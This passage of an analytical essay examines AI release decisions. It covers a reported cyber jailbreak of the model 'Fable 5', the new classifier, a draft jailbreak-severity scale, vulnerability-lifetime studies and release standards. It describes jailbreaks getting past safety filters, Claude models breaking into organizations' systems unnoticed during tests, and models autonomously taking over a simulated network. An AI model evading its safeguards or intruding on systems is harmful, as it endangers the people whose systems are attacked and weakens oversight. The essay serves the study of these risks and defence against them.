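Anthropic is also a little generous to itself in describing the behaviour as routine defensive work. In a later and more detailed account of its filters, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

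- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which the filters should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or breaking into systems, which they should block until the company can limit it to people with a legitimate purpose.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. The filters let much of this through but block a large share as part of the safety margin.
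- **Benign use**, such as debugging, which they should allow.

Finding the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report belongs in the low-risk category. Writing the exploit seems to belong in the high-risk category, so the filters should have caught it, even if every other model would also have written it. The report therefore revealed a real fault in the safeguards, though apparently one with little practical effect. The fault justified a quick repair and a check of how widely the technique worked, but the public evidence did not justify withdrawing the model from everyone for almost three weeks.

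### The new filter and the return

On 26 June the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker. It also says researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

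Both statements come from the company alone. The government's decision to lift the controls is consistent with them, but officials might also have accepted less. The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it does not measure performance against variants designed to avoid the new classifier. FAR.AI's July tests are better evidence about the safeguards in general, because an outside group ran them. None of the 1,500 fixed attacks produced a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

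Anthropic acknowledges that the repair, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Because malicious requests are rare, even a small increase in the false-alarm rate affects many innocent users. If, for example, one coding request in 10,000 is malicious and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one it stops.

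Anthropic did later loosen a different filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because the alternative was delaying the whole release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In its own tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 still doesn't help with professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design.

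This is a second kind of phasing, by subject instead of by user. Everyone could use the model for programming and writing immediately, while access for biology expanded in steps as the filter improved. This approach suits dangers confined to a few subjects, and an early mistake causes users some inconvenience instead of exposing the world to a new weapon. It works less well for cybersecurity, because repairing a program and attacking it require many of the same skills.

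### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June neither Anthropic nor the government could cite an agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak had to be before a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic therefore began developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It outlined four criteria when it announced Fable 5's return, and soon afterwards published a fuller draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

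Assessors first score the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, and misuse would have severe results |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
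| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Assessors then add the four scores, and the total determines the level, except that a jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 however broad, easy or well known it is. Assessors may raise this level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another.

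The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would be rated severe because it would give an attacker something new and valuable. A jailbreak that got a present-day model to find the same flaw would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it and the capability gain is zero.

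If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, the bypass in Amazon's report also provides no capability gain and belongs at CJS-0. The scale deserves some suspicion, because a company wrote it just after a dispute that the scale would have settled in that company's favour. Its principle is still reasonable, since a jailbreak does little harm if it only gives people what they already have. Who does the scoring matters more, because a developer that assesses its own jailbreaks also picks the models to compare them with and judges whether the answers are equivalent.

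Measuring a jailbreak's severity against other available tools creates a further problem. The danger from Log4Shell fell because defenders learned to detect and repair it. But jailbreaks of every other model can also be rated less severe because a competitor has released a capable model with weak safeguards, which makes the world more dangerous. Each company could then truthfully report that jailbreaks of its own model add nothing, and none would have a reason to fix them. This seems possible, since FAR.AI could buy a universal jailbreak of one leading model for $58.

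A technique's discoverability score can change overnight. A technique known only to one trusted researcher scores zero, but it gets the full score as soon as somebody posts it online. A developer that postponed a repair because of the first rating might then have to rush it. The other scores can also change, so a rating needs a date and regular review.

Anthropic describes the scale as an early draft and has asked for criticism. It promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, and it is setting up a team to monitor important reporting channels day and night. It has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, where researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. This partly addresses Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that outside researchers have no safe way to report jailbreaks,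 although the programme covers only one model and only cyber jailbreaks.

### What trusted partners can find

Early-access partners are good at finding some kinds of problem because they use the model for demanding work, have staff who understand its output and can contact the developer directly. If the model damages a codebase or reports vulnerabilities that don't exist, they will notice and complain. Their work also shows what skilled people can achieve with the model, which a benchmark may underestimate.

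Releases to selected partners provide much weaker evidence about misuse. A developer chooses partners because they are unlikely to attack anyone, so it should expect to see little or no misuse at this stage whether or not the safeguards work. Even a canary release to a small random group of users may include no attackers, and a group chosen for its trustworthiness is even less likely to include one.

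The Amazon researchers show that a partner can find a bypass when it looks for one. But a partner then reports the bypass, whereas an attacker would keep it secret, try it on harder targets, combine it with other techniques and perhaps sell it. A partner's report can therefore establish that a bypass exists without establishing its extent, which Anthropic and its critics disagreed about in June.

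Partners can only test what the developer gives them. Partners had Mythos Preview for two months before Fable 5 came out, but Fable 5's safety depended on much stronger filters than Mythos Preview had. Users and researchers exposed Fable 5's most visible problems within three days of its public release. A developer could get better evidence by adding a stage in which a small random sample of the public uses the filtered version. For Fable 5, this stage would have shown how often the filters blocked questions like the one about protein. The sample would probably not have included skilled attackers, so the developer would have to pay some to take part.

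A partner stage gives defenders and the developer time, whatever the partners find. Defenders can use the model to repair software before attackers have anything as good, and the developer can work on its filters. Under the severity scale, waiting also lowers the harm a later jailbreak can do, provided the gap closes because defenders have caught up. The benefit lasts only until someone else releases a comparable model with fewer restrictions, as the two graduates did with their replica of GPT-2.

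### Models that cannot be recalled

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within about a day because the model ran only on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. For the same reason, it could add a classifier in July and relax another in August. It also keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it admits has hurt it with customers.

None of this is possible once a developer publishes a model's weights. *Gemma 4* reports that developers have downloaded Google's open Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. If someone found a dangerous ability in one of them, Google could publish a safer version but couldn't remove the old copies. External filters like Fable 5's offer no protection either, because anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave the filters out. They can also train the model further until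 it stops refusing.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are published, so phasing has to happen before publication. The developer can offer the model through its own servers for some months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable. GPT-2's staged release was a weaker safeguard because OpenAI published weights at every stage, so it could only have stopped later releases if it had found a problem.

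Publishing a model's weights also helps testing, because outsiders can then run tests that need the model's internals, such as the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues. However, they normally get that access only when the developer loses the ability to withdraw the model. A developer could give the weights to a few testers beforehand, but every extra copy makes a leak more likely, and a leak is as irreversible as publication.

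## What years of live operation reveal

Years of live use give good evidence about a system's accidents but much weaker evidence about attacks, because a clean record can also mean that few people looked for a way in, or that nobody noticed those who found one. Owners still often cite such a record as evidence that their system is secure.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

In 1984 Edward Adams published an analysis of the design errors that customers had reported in IBM's software from 1975 to 1980. He estimated that many of these faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) attributes a third of the reports to such faults, while *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, 2005) puts them at more than 60% of the faults. The two figures may use different cutoffs for how rare a fault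 had to be. On either figure, a large share of the known faults caused failures far too rarely for testers to expect to find them.

Customers ran into these faults because so many machines ran the software. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of use on a single machine causes two a year across 10,000 machines. Littlewood notes that the systems had many thousands of such faults and still worked acceptably. Fenton and Neil (1999) point out in *Software metrics* that a small share of the faults caused most of the failures. Users run into those few faults early and the developer removes them, so a program can become reliable while most of its faults remain. By Littlewood's figures, Windows went from one failure in about 300 hours to one in about 3,000, even as it grew larger and more complex.

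Adams concluded that, once code had been used a good deal, a typical customer should usually wait for a fault to cause trouble before installing the fix, because fixes can introduce new errors. This advice is sensible for accidental failures but bad for vulnerabilities, because an attacker who learns what triggers a fault can trigger it immediately, even if normal use would do so only once in 5,000 years on average.

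### OpenBSD's supply of flaws

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla examined how quickly people found vulnerabilities in four operating systems and saw no convincing slowdown in three of them. If the rate really is constant, finding and fixing flaws may hardly reduce the number that remain.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. If vulnerabilities were not getting scarcer there, they probably weren't anywhere. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched old versions of the source code to find when each first appeared. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3, the first version they studied. That is about the share the code's age would suggest, since at least 61% of the lines in the last version they studied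 had not changed since version 2.3.

Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the reports estimated that the rate fell from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models and only this one fitted acceptably, so the estimate of 42 is uncertain. The decline in reports doesn't depend on the model, but it was slow. All of the old vulnerabilities were in the code before version 2.3 was released, and half of them lasted at least 2.6 years after the release.

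Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, for a total of 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from Firefox. They found fewer vulnerabilities per line of code in later releases of both programs, although newly written code was not clearly safer than before. Part of the fall comes from how they measured it. The count for a 1999 release includes flaws found over the next 21 years, while the count for a 2019 release includes only those found within about a year. Later releases would therefore look better even if people kept finding flaws at a constant rate. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the last few releases, but it affects earlier ones too.

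In their data, half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted more than 477 days and a tenth lasted more than 7.3 years. Their median is shorter than Ozment and Schechter's partly because they dated each flaw from the latest change to the affected lines, while the earlier study used the earliest possible date when in doubt. Some Linux vulnerabilities also last for many years. *Good enough reliability models* plots how long 2,860 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel survived. The curve drops steeply for the first 1,000 days, then more slowly until it ends after more than 16 years.

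These lifetimes cover only flaws that somebody eventually reported. The ones that nobody has found yet may have lasted longer than any of them.

### The quiet months after release

Users report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, found a different pattern for vulnerabilities in 700 releases of 38 popular programs. The first vulnerability typically took 110 days to become public. In 62% of the releases, that wait was longer than the wait between the first and second vulnerabilities. If people found vulnerabilities at a constant rate, this would happen in only half.

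The effect is real, but it varied from year to year. The share ranged from 49% to 71% in the years the paper lists, so in some years there was no effect. One vulnerability can also affect several releases of a program, so the 700 cases are not independent. The paper's headline ratio is a little doubtful too. The paper reports that the first wait was 1.54 times the second for the median release, but only 1.23 times for open-source programs and 1.48 times for closed-source ones. The overall median should fall between the last two figures, unless the few releases left out of that comparison were very unusual.

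Clark and colleagues think that attackers need time to learn how a new program works. This fits their finding that releases which reused more old code had shorter quiet periods before the first known vulnerability, presumably because attackers already knew that code. A new product's first few months without a known vulnerability may therefore mean only that attackers are still learning it. Claude Fable 5 had almost no quiet period, and jailbreakers already had years of practice on similar models.

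### Flaws that somebody is keeping secret

Some people who find a vulnerability don't report it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, draws on the records of a private group that found zero-days and wrote exploits for them between 2002 and 2016. On average, the vulnerabilities became public 6.9 years after the group found them. Writing an exploit took a median of 22 days.

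In a talk also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) reports that a quarter of the 207 exploits lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the group's stock in a typical 90-day period, 5.7% in a typical year and 40% over the full 14 years.

The yearly figure depends heavily on the method. If vulnerabilities became public at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13% would become public each year, more than twice the 5.7% figure. The 5.7% figure is lower partly because it includes vulnerabilities the group added during the year, which outsiders had less time to find.

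The records also come from only one group, and Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that supplies zero-days, put the average life of a zero-day closer to one year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that RAND measured how often a vulnerability became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry more about how often a hostile government finds the same one and also keeps it secret. Public records would not show those secret discoveries.

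Even if Brown's estimate is closer to the truth, the study is direct evidence that running without apparent trouble does not prove a system secure. For years, owners of the affected systems could truthfully say they knew of no flaw, while a group of strangers had a working method of breaking in.

### Reports and search effort

The number of vulnerabilities that people report depends on how many there are, how easy they are to find and how hard people look. If half as many remain but people look twice as hard, the number of reports stays about the same. Vulnerabilities could therefore have been getting scarcer even though Rescorla's rates stayed constant. The decline in OpenBSD could also be due to a loss of interest, although people would have had to halve their efforts on the old code to account for the whole decline. Ozment and Schechter could not check this, because vulnerability reports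 don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill.

Their data do provide limited evidence that people report more vulnerabilities in code that gets more scrutiny. Code added in version 2.4 had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, almost four times the figure for the original code. That version introduced OpenSSL and another security component. Failures in these components matter more, and more people look for flaws in them.

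Fenton and Neil describe a similar pattern in a large commercial system. Nearly all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then had almost no failures in use. Testers had probably examined those modules thoroughly, but nobody had recorded how much work they did. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This may be because more people produce more fixes, or because more flaws draw in more people.

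Buyers who compare products by their past vulnerabilities face the same difficulty. Christey (2006) argued in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* that a long history of bugs is no guide to a product's current security, and that buyers should ask who has audited it, how thoroughly, and how complex the latest flaws are. Cowan (2006), replying on the same mailing list, thought the past record was a very good predictor, because a product's security changes only when something else changes, such as its maintainer. Cowan's rule works reasonably well while the developers' habits and the search effort stay the same, but the search effort changed enormously in 2026.

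### The "proven in use" argument

Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, a company can try to show from a record of past operation that existing software is reliable enough. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes the standard's guidance on this as sparse and sometimes misleading, and sets out the conditions for doing it.

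Under the zero-failure bound, a company needs 30 million hours without a failure to show at 95% confidence that software fails less than once in 10 million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client who has logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it for a critical task. The logs cover more than three times the hours required, but the argument that they show the system is reliable enough usually fails anyway.

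Predicting a system's behavior from its past operation requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as past ones. An operating system retains state from the time it starts, so everything it receives between start-up and shutdown counts as one long input. The same sequence will almost never occur twice, and the client has no practical way to show that future sequences will follow the same distribution.

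Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new distributions of inputs must be identical. That is stricter than is mathematically necessary, since extra tests can make up for modest changes in how common each input is, but they can't make up for an input that never occurred before. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a certain combination of inputs switches on. The old records don't contain that combination. If the new use occasionally produces it, the software stops doing its critical job, even though every other input is the same as before.

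The chance of failure must also stay constant. A constant chance in turn implies an unchanged program, since any change can add or remove a fault. Finally, somebody must have noticed and recorded every failure, including any that another failure hid. An attacker can break each of these conditions:

| Condition | Ordinary use | Use with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Future inputs resemble past ones | Roughly true if the job stays the same | The attacker looks for inputs that have never occurred |
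| Each run is independent of earlier ones | True if the program returns to a known state | The attacker repeats and adapts whatever worked |
| The chance of failure stays constant | True if the program and its use don't change | It jumps when somebody finds or publishes a flaw |
| Somebody notices every failure | Crashes and wrong results are often visible | The attacker tries to leave no sign |

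Ladkin and Littlewood do not analyse security, but they note in a footnote that a malicious insider who knew how to switch on the maintenance mode could keep the software out of action almost continually. They also describe a program whose developer said it did not depend on GPS, the satellite navigation system. Assessors tested this by switching on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Running the program without a jammer nearby, for however long, would not have revealed the dependence.

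The last condition in the table is often the hardest to check. When Claude models broke into three organizations' systems during tests, two of the organizations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so their own records would have shown those days as free of failures.

AI models rarely stay the same long enough to build such a record, because developers replace them within months and rewrite their instructions even more often. If a company has sold chatbots safely for three years, that is some evidence about its staff and monitoring, but very little about the model it released last week.

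### Waymo's driverless miles

A long record is more useful when no one is looking for weaknesses to exploit. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The company did the analysis itself, but injury crashes are hard to overlook, and the mileage is large enough to measure even fairly rare events. If a certain kind of crash had never happened in those miles, the zero-failure bound would put its rate below one per 90 million miles on similar roads.

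A self-driving car's past miles are a fair guide to its future ones because next month's hazards will mostly resemble last month's. Rain, potholes and careless drivers don't adapt to the car's software, and a pedestrian who steps out in front of it hasn't learned from earlier cars which movement will confuse it.

A driving record is most informative about similar roads. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Its cars continued to operate on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, but a city record is weak evidence about freeway construction sites. It is no evidence about attacks on the cars' software, because an intruder could affect many cars at once after hundreds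 of millions of uneventful miles.

### How AI changed the search

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The flaw had been in the code for nearly all of the 22 years that the two OpenBSD studies covered, but neither study could count it because nobody had found it yet. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

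By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Software can't have become twice as bad in a year, so this is the clearest case so far of reported flaws increasing because people searched harder for them.

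The share of these vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, but the total doubled, so the number exploited also doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. The steady share suggests that defenders and researchers, rather than attackers, are finding most of the new vulnerabilities.

Repairs have not kept up with discovery everywhere. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Volunteer projects don't have Microsoft's staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI. The list marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the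 flaws had a recorded fix, though the true number may be higher if the list is out of date. Until the maintainers fix the rest, an attacker with a similar model can look for the same flaws.

PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, had a near miss in October 2026. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to audit it and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to work them out before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

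Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but no mass exploitation had been reported, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Fast repair and the temporary restrictions may have helped. The main lesson about PHP itself is that years of use on most of the world's websites had not revealed two flaws that an AI-assisted audit could find.

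### Attackers who improve after the release

A clean record also covers only the attackers active at the time. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks built for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models took over the institute's hardest network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

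OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, never succeeded on that network. The Institute had first seen a model beat its small, weakly defended network only in April. A company with similar defences could have stopped every AI attacker available in the summer, but by December that record would have been no evidence that it was secure.

The conditions favoured the models. The Institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. But these conditions don't explain why newer models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so the result is good evidence of how quickly attackers can improve, though weaker evidence of what they could do to a particular company.

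### Getting evidence from a system in use

Live operation produces evidence about attacks only if the developer arranges for it. Developers need logs first, because a breach that leaves no record looks the same as no breach. Logs are most valuable after somebody discovers a new kind of attack, when the developer can search them for earlier signs of it, but many don't go back far enough. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days and then learns of a vulnerability that a private group has known about for 6.9 years, it can check less than 4% of that period. Developers also need to store logs where an intruder on the main system can't delete them.

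Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, provide evidence of how much it costs to find one. Before working with Ozment, Schechter proposed a market in undiscovered vulnerabilities, in which the price would approximate the cost of finding one. A bounty is a crude version of this. If a company offers $100,000 for a certain kind of break-in and nobody claims the money for a year, finding a way in may well cost a skilled person more than $100,000.

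A lack of reports may also mean that nobody tried to find a flaw, or that somebody sold it to a buyer who paid more. Ozment and Schechter noted in 2006 that organizations were already buying vulnerabilities without disclosing their prices. A company can partly resolve this uncertainty by recording the search as well as its results. Anthropic estimated the hours that its invited red teamers had spent, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak was informative. Most public bounty programmes count only reports and payments, so months with few reports are hard to interpret.

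Outsiders also need a private channel to someone who will understand what they send. Chen's private email led Apache to fix Log4Shell, while löser's public complaint in 2014 did not. Some places now legally require companies to pass on certain reports.

Fast repair matters for the evidence from live operation as well as for users' safety. If a report sits in a queue for months, the developer knows where the system is weak but hasn't made it stronger. Each repair also changes the system, so strictly it begins a new operating record. Earlier hours of operation still count for something when a repair changes three lines of code, but for much less when it replaces a whole component.

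### Whether fixing flaws reduces their number

To illustrate Rescorla's doubt, suppose that a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities and its developers find and fix 50 of them. An attacker who finds vulnerabilities at random loses only 5% of the possible targets and will hardly notice. The low rates of rediscovery that RAND found are consistent with this. Ablon gives two possible explanations. Vulnerabilities may be so dense that removing one helps little, or so hard to find that two people seldom find the same one. It isn't possible to tell from the data which is right.

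The OpenBSD results are the best evidence on the other side. Reports of old vulnerabilities fell by half in a system whose developers worked hard to remove them, and a shrinking supply is a more likely explanation than a loss of interest. But the decline took seven and a half years, and at least one serious flaw from that period lasted until 2026. Fixing flaws seems to reduce their number slowly in code that developers otherwise leave alone.

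AI may make each fix more valuable. Attackers who all use the same few AI systems will tend to find the same flaws, rather than a random selection. If the 50 vulnerabilities that the developers fixed are the 50 that an attacker's model would have found first, the attacker loses nearly all the easy targets instead of 5%. This is an inference from how overlapping searches work, and it holds only until a better model comes out, but it is still a strong reason to fix the flaws that AI has already found before looking for thousands more.

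New code adds flaws even as old ones are fixed. Each OpenBSD version in the first study added or changed between 0.3 and 2.2 million lines, and Shi and colleagues found no clear sign that developers' code was getting safer. Old code that people keep checking for flaws and seldom change is therefore the most likely to be running out of them, while a product's newest features are the least likely, however long the product has been on the market.

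## Deciding on release when some attacks are unknown

A developer deciding whether to release a new product has no record of its live use, and the product probably still has many undiscovered flaws. Developers and their critics disagree about how much evidence the decision needs. They use four standards of proof, which can lead to different decisions on the same evidence.

### An example

Suppose a developer thinks a finished system has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, which would cost $200 million if the system were released to everyone. The expected loss from releasing it now is $20 million. Another month of testing would cost $8 million, including delayed sales, and would have a 50% chance of finding the flaw, if it exists, early enough to fix it cheaply. The extra testing would therefore reduce the expected loss by $10 million, which is more than it costs. If the chance of a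 flaw were 8%, the testing would break even.

The developer could also stage the rollout. Suppose that, if the flaw exists, the first stage has a 50% chance of revealing it, at a loss of $2 million. The expected loss is then 10% × (50% × $2 million + 50% × $200 million), or $10.1 million. This works only if ordinary use triggers the flaw. If only attackers would trigger it, and they wait for the full release, the first stage reveals nothing and the expected loss is still $20 million.

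This table gives the expected cost of each plan in millions of dollars, including the cost of testing. It assumes that testing and staging find flaws independently.

| Plan | Ordinary use can reveal the flaw | Attackers wait |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Test for a month, then release to everyone | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Release in stages now | 10.1 | 20.0 |
| Test for a month, then release in stages | 13.1 | 18.0 |

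If ordinary use can reveal the flaw, the cheapest plan is to skip the extra month of testing and stage the rollout. If attackers would wait for the full release to exploit it, the extra month is worth its cost and staging adds nothing. A developer that plans to stage the rollout anyway should do the extra month of testing if it thinks ordinary use would reveal fewer than about 40% of serious flaws.

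A month of tests that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 5.3%. A second, equally effective month would save only $5.3 million and cost $8 million. On these figures, the developer should stop testing after the first month, even though there is still about a 5.3% chance of a flaw.

### Four standards of proof

**No release until safety is shown.** *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI to present evidence that certain risks stay below limits set by a regulator. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends a milder version, in which companies commit not to deploy future generations of AI until a written safety argument has passed internal review. The best argument for this standard is that some harm is irreversible and falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Suppose a regulator required the chance of a serious flaw in the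 example to be below 1%, and each month of testing would find half of any remaining flaws. The developer would need four months of testing without a finding, at a cost of $32 million, which is more than the expected loss from releasing immediately. That cost makes sense if the damage includes deaths or other harm not counted in the $200 million.

**One standard is to release a system if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) aims to ensure that the benefits of the company's models outweigh their downsides for the world as a whole. The company's regular risk reports must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. This standard counts the benefits lost to delay, which can be large if, for example, a model helps defenders repair software. But a system can meet the standard before it is sensible to release it. If the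 example system would bring $50 million in benefits, it meets the standard today, even though another month of testing would still save more than it costs. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify.

**One standard is to release a system if it adds little risk to what is already available.** This added risk is called marginal risk. Meta's framework, for example, sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon also indicated that they might compare their models' risks with those of competitors. The best argument for this standard is that withholding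 a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5. If attackers could do 90% of the damage in the example with another product, the release would add only $2 million to the expected loss. The extra month would then save $1 million, and would be worth its cost only if the chance of a flaw exceeded 80%.

That argument applies to the misuse of an AI model, where attackers want the model's help, but not to a flaw that exposes the product's own users, because a competitor's insecure product doesn't put those users at risk.

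**Release in steps in order to learn.** OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI had earlier reported that, in its first two years of offering models to outside developers, misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. The best argument for this standard is that use can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions and then restored limited access. This approach requires early failures to be visible and small enough to recover from, which they are not when an attacker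 waits to act.

### Where the 10% comes from

Every calculation in the example starts from the 10% chance of a flaw, the figure with the least support. Tests can show how often a system fails on the kinds of input they use, but they can't measure the chance of an attack that nobody has imagined, because testers can't sample such attacks.

The developer could look at its past products instead. If one of its last ten releases had a serious flaw, the obvious estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The extra month is well worth the money at the upper end of that range but not at the lower end. The true rate may also be higher than the record suggests, because some of the other nine releases may have flaws that nobody has found yet, and attackers now have better tools.

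The value of the extra month also depends on what makes up the 10%. Suppose that 6 of the 10 percentage points come from kinds of flaw that the testers know how to look for, and 4 come from attacks they haven't imagined. The extra month can find only the first kind, so it saves $6 million and no longer covers its cost. Greater worry about unimagined attacks is therefore a better reason to hire testers who work differently, or to limit the damage that any flaw can do, than to run more of the same tests.

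A made-up probability can also lead engineers to improve the wrong part of a system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup's failure rate is one in 100 and C's is one in 100,000. Engineers commonly assign the program an implausibly low failure rate, which makes C look like the part to improve. If the evidence supports only one in 100 for the program, and the program and backup fail independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. That is ten times as often as C, so the engineers should work on them first.

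### Break-even and worst-case rules

A developer who can't estimate the chance of a flaw may still be able to judge whether it is above the break-even point. This is easy when the potential loss is very large or very small. If the flaw would cost $20 billion, the extra month is worth it whenever the chance exceeds 0.08%, and few people could confidently rule that out for a new system. At $20 million, the break-even point is 80%, so the month is rarely worth it. At $200 million, the break-even point is 8%, and informed people could reasonably disagree about whether the chance is higher than that.

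Another approach is to ignore probabilities and choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. An immediate release can cost at most $200 million. Testing first can cost $208 million, because the testers may miss the flaw. This approach therefore rules out the extra month of testing and any other test that can miss the flaw.

A variant compares each plan with the best choice in hindsight. If the developer releases now and the month of testing would have found the flaw, it loses $192 million more than it needed to. If it tests first, the most it can lose unnecessarily is the $8 million it spent. Testing is therefore the better plan under this rule, which seems sensible here, but the result would be the same if the chance of a flaw were one in a billion.

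Ziosi and colleagues mention a less extreme method, robust decision making, in which planners for climate and disaster risks test each option against many plausible futures and judge the results by several measures. The developer could recalculate the table with the chance of a flaw varied from 1% to 40%, and look for a plan that does tolerably well across that range. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such methods are largely untested for advanced AI.

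### Limiting harm without finding the flaw

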